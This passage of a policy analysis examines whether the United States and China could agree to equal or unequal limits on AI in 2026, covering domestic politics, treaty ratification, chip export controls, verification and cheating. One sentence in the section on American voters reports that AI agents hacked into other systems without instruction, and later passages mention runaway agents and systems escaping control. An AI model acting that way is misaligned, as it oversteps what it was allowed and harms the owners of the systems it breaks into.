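American officials are the source for both of these results. The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions neither the guardrails nor the military pledge. It quotes no promise on AI, only Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against its security risks and keep it under human control. These reports also do not describe a session of the new dialogue, which was due in November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

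These agreements set the same very low minimum for both countries. At a press conference on September 28, a foreign reporter suggested to China's foreign ministry that the new mechanism reflected American thinking more than Chinese. China had favored broad multilateral rules, while the United States wanted only safety talks and warnings. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not dispute this, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). If the reporter was right, the two countries did no more than the less ambitious one wanted, as Underdal's law predicts.

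### The American case

American officials mainly want to keep their lead in AI. On September 13, Trump played down the need to check AI development because he worried about losing ground to China, and he argued that winning the race would itself help with the risks (ABC11, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). On September 29, he said he did not want to govern AI with Xi because it would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). The same article quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson's warning that heavy regulation would mean "we'll lose the race to China".

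Trump had softened his language by November, when he accepted "minimum guardrails", but on the same day he said he would not allow strong regulations that try to control the technology.

Bessent told CNBC that American labs must stay ahead because their lead is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. By that reasoning, a treaty duty that slowed American companies would make the United States less safe even if China kept its own promises.

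A second American demand is reciprocity. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In trade, the two governments use the word loosely enough to allow different concessions of equal size. Each has agreed to consider tariff cuts on about $30 billion of the other's goods. The Chinese cuts would include farm products, while the American ones would cover mostly consumer goods. An exchange of different AI duties could count as reciprocal in the same way. But nobody can put a dollar value on an inspection or an unreleased model, so each side could claim it was giving more.

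The third American theme is a refusal to be governed from outside. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That objection would apply to an international body with power over American labs, such as the council in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, but much less to a bilateral deal in which each government checks the other.

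American voters are more cautious about AI than their president. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73 percent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good. The poll came after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had hacked into other systems without being instructed to. Voters who favor slowing AI might not favor doing so under a deal with China, and the surveys on climate suggest that support would depend heavily on what China had to do.

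#### What approval would require

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the US senators present, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. Unequal duties could lose a treaty the votes it needs in two ways. The Byrd-Hagel resolution opposed leaving a rival with no binding duty, and the Jackson amendment opposed an American ceiling below the rival's.

A president can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majority, as Richard Nixon did for the 1972 missile agreement, or sign an executive agreement on his own authority. An executive agreement is enough to set up a dialogue or an incident channel, but probably not to stop an American company from training a model, because the president would need a law giving him that power. Trump's executive order of June 2026 only asks developers to submit their most advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before releasing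 them to trusted partners. A 1961 law also requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any obligation to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way, and senators could argue that it covers advanced AI.

Export law already lets the administration decide which chips China may buy, so Trump could deliver an American concession on chips far more easily than a limit on American labs. A later president could reverse either if it rested on an executive agreement. China has already seen one channel for AI talks disappear after an election, and it might ask for more in return for promises that could last only two years.

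China's legislature is unlikely to reject a treaty that the leadership wants. The harder bargaining probably happens earlier, among ministries and companies, as it did when China considered joining the ozone treaty.

### The Chinese case

China claims a right to develop AI and also calls for shared rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 holds that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or strength, and opposes technological monopolies and unilateral restrictions. Guo repeated in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for building a fair system. These principles would support looser limits for countries that are behind, but they give China no reason to accept permanently stricter limits than the United States.

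The United States already imposes the restriction China most objects to, export controls that limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. China complains that the controls hold its companies back (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026), and it can describe them as an unequal duty that it never accepted. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again and extended them to data centers in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips among the big disputes that the meeting left open.

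But China does not seem to want the chips on offer. According to Fudan University, Trump said after the May summit that China had not approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 because "they want to develop their own". Bessent reported in November that Chinese orders were still few. If so, the H200 would be a poor side payment. China would probably want more advanced chips, or the machines that make them, and the American government would find selling either much harder to defend.

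China's claim to lighter duties as a developing country has also become weaker, partly by its own choice. In September 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced that China would seek no new special treatment in current or future World Trade Organization negotiations, though it kept its developing-country status there and the privileges it already had. The announcement does not cover AI, but it shows that China can give up new claims to leniency while still calling itself a developing country. In May 2026 its foreign ministry called China and the United States the "two leading AI powers" (statement on gov.cn). Having described itself this way, China would struggle to justify a lighter AI duty on grounds of poverty, and would more likely cite the American lead and the chip controls.

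Some Chinese institutions already take precautions against extreme risks. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's commentary *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), the Shanghai AI Lab, working with the safety organization Concordia, requires tests for extremely dangerous abilities before release, and Chinese standards take a similar approach. But these rules are for China's own developers and create no obligations to the United States.

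The state-run China Daily quotes a speaker named Teng, who said that "cooperation is not a concession; it is responsible self-protection". He suggested limiting it to areas of shared risk, such as AI-enabled crime, attacks by non-state groups and the safety testing of models. Cooperation in these areas would not restrict how capable a Chinese model could become.

### Does the leader have to go first?

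China would most likely argue that the United States should bear a heavier duty because the country in the lead creates the newest risks. American labs usually reach a new level of ability first, so they also encounter its dangers first, as the runaway agents of 2026 suggest. China already uses similar reasoning about nuclear weapons when it assigns "special and primary responsibilities" to the countries with the largest arsenals, the United States and Russia.

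The argument is stronger in one way than the climate version, because it holds people responsible for what they are doing now rather than for what their ancestors did. But it justifies a smaller difference in duties than it seems to, because Chinese companies reach the same abilities within months and often publish their models' weights. American restraint without a Chinese promise would therefore delay a new danger only briefly. The R Street Institute adds that other countries could use that time to catch up with or pass the United States.

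The reasoning also applies to China wherever it leads. Its companies lead in publishing powerful models, which nobody can undo, so by the same logic China should act first on that. The argument therefore supports a duty on whoever is creating the new risk, in any country. A threshold that binds each developer who reaches it would impose that duty without naming the United States.

### Would the follower catch up?

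The main American objection is that China would use any pause to close the gap. Under a common ceiling on model ability, it almost certainly would, so the disagreement is over what happens after it catches up. If China also stops at the ceiling, it can gain a lead only by cheating or leaving the agreement.

China would also find it harder to pull ahead than to catch up. Chinese developers can learn from the answers and published research of stronger American models, but they would soon have nothing more to learn from a frozen American frontier. The United States would still have far more computing power if the ceiling were lifted. Bessent himself thinks that China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind". If he is right, the United States would lose its lead in models for a time after a pause of several months, but it would keep the resources to rebuild that lead.

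How much this loss matters depends on why a government wants the lead. A government that fears cyberattacks using Chinese models would lose some protection. One that mainly fears an accident would be less concerned about being level with China, since a system that escapes control could harm both countries whoever built it. In the two-party model, this fear makes each side value the other's restraint more. The two sides may also fear different things, with China worried about secret American systems and the United States about freely available Chinese ones, which gives them something to trade.

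So far the two leaders do not seem to share this fear. Xi has called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump has called warnings about its threat to humanity a "hoax". R. David Edelman said the unofficial AI dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run for seven years takes place in a context "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest" (Brookings (2026)). Official talks also lack trust, and they have less mutual interest to rely on when one of the two leaders doubts that the shared danger exists.

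### Would undetected cheating make any limit one-sided?

The R Street Institute objects that a limit restrains only those who honor it. Its most worrying example is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history, while other members kept their promises. The institute thinks the problem would be worse with AI, because outsiders cannot tell whether a research program complies with a treaty, and because AI has no measure equivalent to naval tonnage.

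The biological treaty is a good warning, but it had no inspections. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors watched missiles being destroyed and monitored factory gates for years. Large AI training runs need many thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so their sites are hard to hide from satellites. Chips are therefore the closest equivalent to tonnage, and Scher and colleagues base their draft treaty on counting chips and monitoring the places that hold them.

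Counting chips answers only part of the objection, because it does not show what the chips are running. Developers also keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing power, so a hidden site too small to matter today could matter in two years.

The damage from cheating also depends on how equal the limits are. The table continues the earlier example, in which the United States starts with 10 units of computing power and China with 1. We assume that both countries use their full allowance and that China hides another half unit.

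| Caps (United States, China) | Ratio if both comply | Ratio if China hides 0.5 units | Hidden units China needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 1 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0 |
| 5 and 3 | 1.7 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 2 |
| 5 and 1 | 5 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 | 4 |

Under equal caps, a country that hid any chips would pull ahead. Under caps of 5 for the United States and 1 for China, China would have to hide four times as much as it declared to match the American total. The margin is smaller between companies. If the leading labs kept their present shares, a lab that was behind could draw level by hiding a little less than one unit. Even so, the risk of undetected cheating gives the leader a reason to prefer unequal limits to a common one.

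China has reason to dislike unequal duties. American companies keep their strongest models private, sometimes for months, so China also has cause to suspect cheating, and it would already be behind if the United States cheated. Both countries would have to accept inspections, which is harder to arrange because Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, objects to outside control.

Officials would also need technical help to design unequal duties. The institute complains that China sent diplomats instead of engineers to the earlier talks, and that the US Treasury now leads the American side. The institute still supports dialogue, crisis channels and voluntary norms, as long as they do not become enforceable limits.

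Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend starting with a regular, narrow forum, modeled partly on the one where the two militaries discuss safety at sea. Such a forum could let engineers test inspection methods at a few sites before either government relied on them. This would ease R Street's worry but not remove it, since a country planning to cheat could comply fully during the trial.

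### What each government could defend at home

The table shows how each government might present six possible packages. The entries are inferences from the statements above, since neither government has commented on most of these packages.

| Package | American defense at home | Chinese defense at home | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same incident reports and testing methods for both | It slows nobody down | Two leading powers act as equals | Vague terms |
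| A threshold that binds whoever reaches it | China has promised to stop at the same point | China has no lower ceiling | American labs would probably stop first |
| China limits the release of weights, and the United States reports on unreleased models | It keeps dangerous models from criminals | The leader accepts scrutiny | Comparing the value of the two duties |
| American chips for Chinese inspections | It opens Chinese data centers | It lifts part of an unfair restriction | Tighter American controls and weak demand for the H200 |
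| An American cap with room for Chinese growth | Few good arguments | Fairness and development | The Senate |
| A fixed ratio that preserves the American lead | It puts the lead in writing | Few good arguments | Chinese memories of imposed terms |

The last two packages seem hardest to win support for, because each gives one side's critics a single number to attack. Opponents of the Washington naval treaty in Japan attacked its 60 percent ratio in this way. Duties that differ in kind are harder to compare or rank, so a government could honestly tell its public that it got the better deal.

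Of the clearly unequal packages, the most promising seems to be one in which China limits the release of model weights and the United States provides reports on its AI development, because each side would get something it says it wants. Bessent objects to Chinese models that attackers can use. According to GCSP, he also said in May that the two countries would create a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. China objects to an American lead whose details it cannot see. But Chinese companies attract users worldwide by giving models away, and American companies would resist sharing secrets with a rival government. Without a new law, Trump could offer only the information that those companies volunteered.

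The threshold would be easier to explain, since the same rule would apply to both countries but bind them at different times. It could satisfy Byrd's demand for a Chinese commitment from the start and Jackson's demand for equal levels. It would still require an American company to stop while it was ahead, which Trump has said he does not want.

### Unwilling, or not yet asked?

There is real evidence that the United States is unwilling to accept limits on AI. Trump, Johnson and Kratsios have all rejected strong controls or shared governance, and the administration tightened chip controls days before a summit. Their statements concern limits of any kind, equal or unequal. Nobody in the administration seems to have said publicly what it would do if China offered to concede more than the United States had to.

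There is little evidence of whether China would accept unequal duties. Its leaders support human control of AI in general terms, but in published statements they have neither offered nor refused to limit Chinese models. According to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026), Trump said on September 24 that China shared his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is". A rival's summary is weak evidence, however, and Xi sounded more open to boundaries the same day. China's refusal to join nuclear talks is better evidence that it would reject a ceiling far below the American one, but it is little guide to whether China would accept a different kind of duty.

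Public statements are also a poor guide to what a government would accept. In Harstad's model, a party that wants a deal may act reluctant in order to get better terms. China, for its part, can call for ambitious global rules with little risk of having to follow them, as long as the United States is sure to block them. China refused to join the ozone treaty until other governments offered money, and then joined within about a year. In 1997 it refused every binding limit on greenhouse gases, but in 2016 it accepted one on HFCs.

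A few small steps would reveal much more about each government's willingness to accept unequal duties than further statements would. China could name a capability level at which it would stop its companies from releasing model weights. The US administration could ask Congress for the power to enforce a limit agreed with another country. Either government could let the other's engineers examine one data center. If both refused such steps after a serious offer, that would be much stronger evidence of unwillingness than anything available now.

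### How other countries might judge a deal between two leaders

A deal between the United States and China would affect many countries that had no part in it. According to GCSP's commentary, India and many poorer countries judge AI rules mainly by who gets access to the best models and on what terms. In 2024 more than 140 countries sponsored a Chinese resolution at the United Nations on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, which suggests the same concern. There is little direct evidence of what these governments would think of a two-power deal, so their likely objections have to be inferred from its design.

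A ceiling that applied only to the two leading countries would place little burden on others and might protect them from accidents. It would also help the other countries' developers catch up. Most would probably welcome it, although those that rely on American or Chinese models would wait longer for better ones.

Countries without advanced AI would have much more reason to object if the United States and China stopped everyone else short of the level the two had already reached. That would repeat the Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states, with less justification, because AI is useful in almost every industry and nuclear weapons are not. These countries could ask for what the treaty promised in 1968, which was access to the civilian technology and a commitment from the privileged states to restrain themselves. The nuclear powers have been slow to keep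 the second promise, so these countries might insist on deadlines.

Some rules would be easier than others to extend beyond the United States and China. According to the commentary, governments as different as those of China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are moving toward similar measures, including safety tests before release and quick reports of serious incidents. South Korea's law and a Chinese standards framework both single out models trained with around 10²⁶ operations, and a draft American bill would use a comparable threshold. If the United States and China built their deal on such measures, other countries could adopt them without accepting a lower status.

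The United States and China would eventually need other countries to help enforce a deal. If only American and Chinese developers faced limits, companies could move their training to data centers elsewhere, as factories may have moved under Kyoto. American officials already worry about this, which is why the November chip rules cover computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. A country that hosts many data centers could ask for something in return for enforcing a deal it did not negotiate, such as guaranteed access to chips and models. China and India made similar demands when rich countries found that they could not protect the ozone layer alone.
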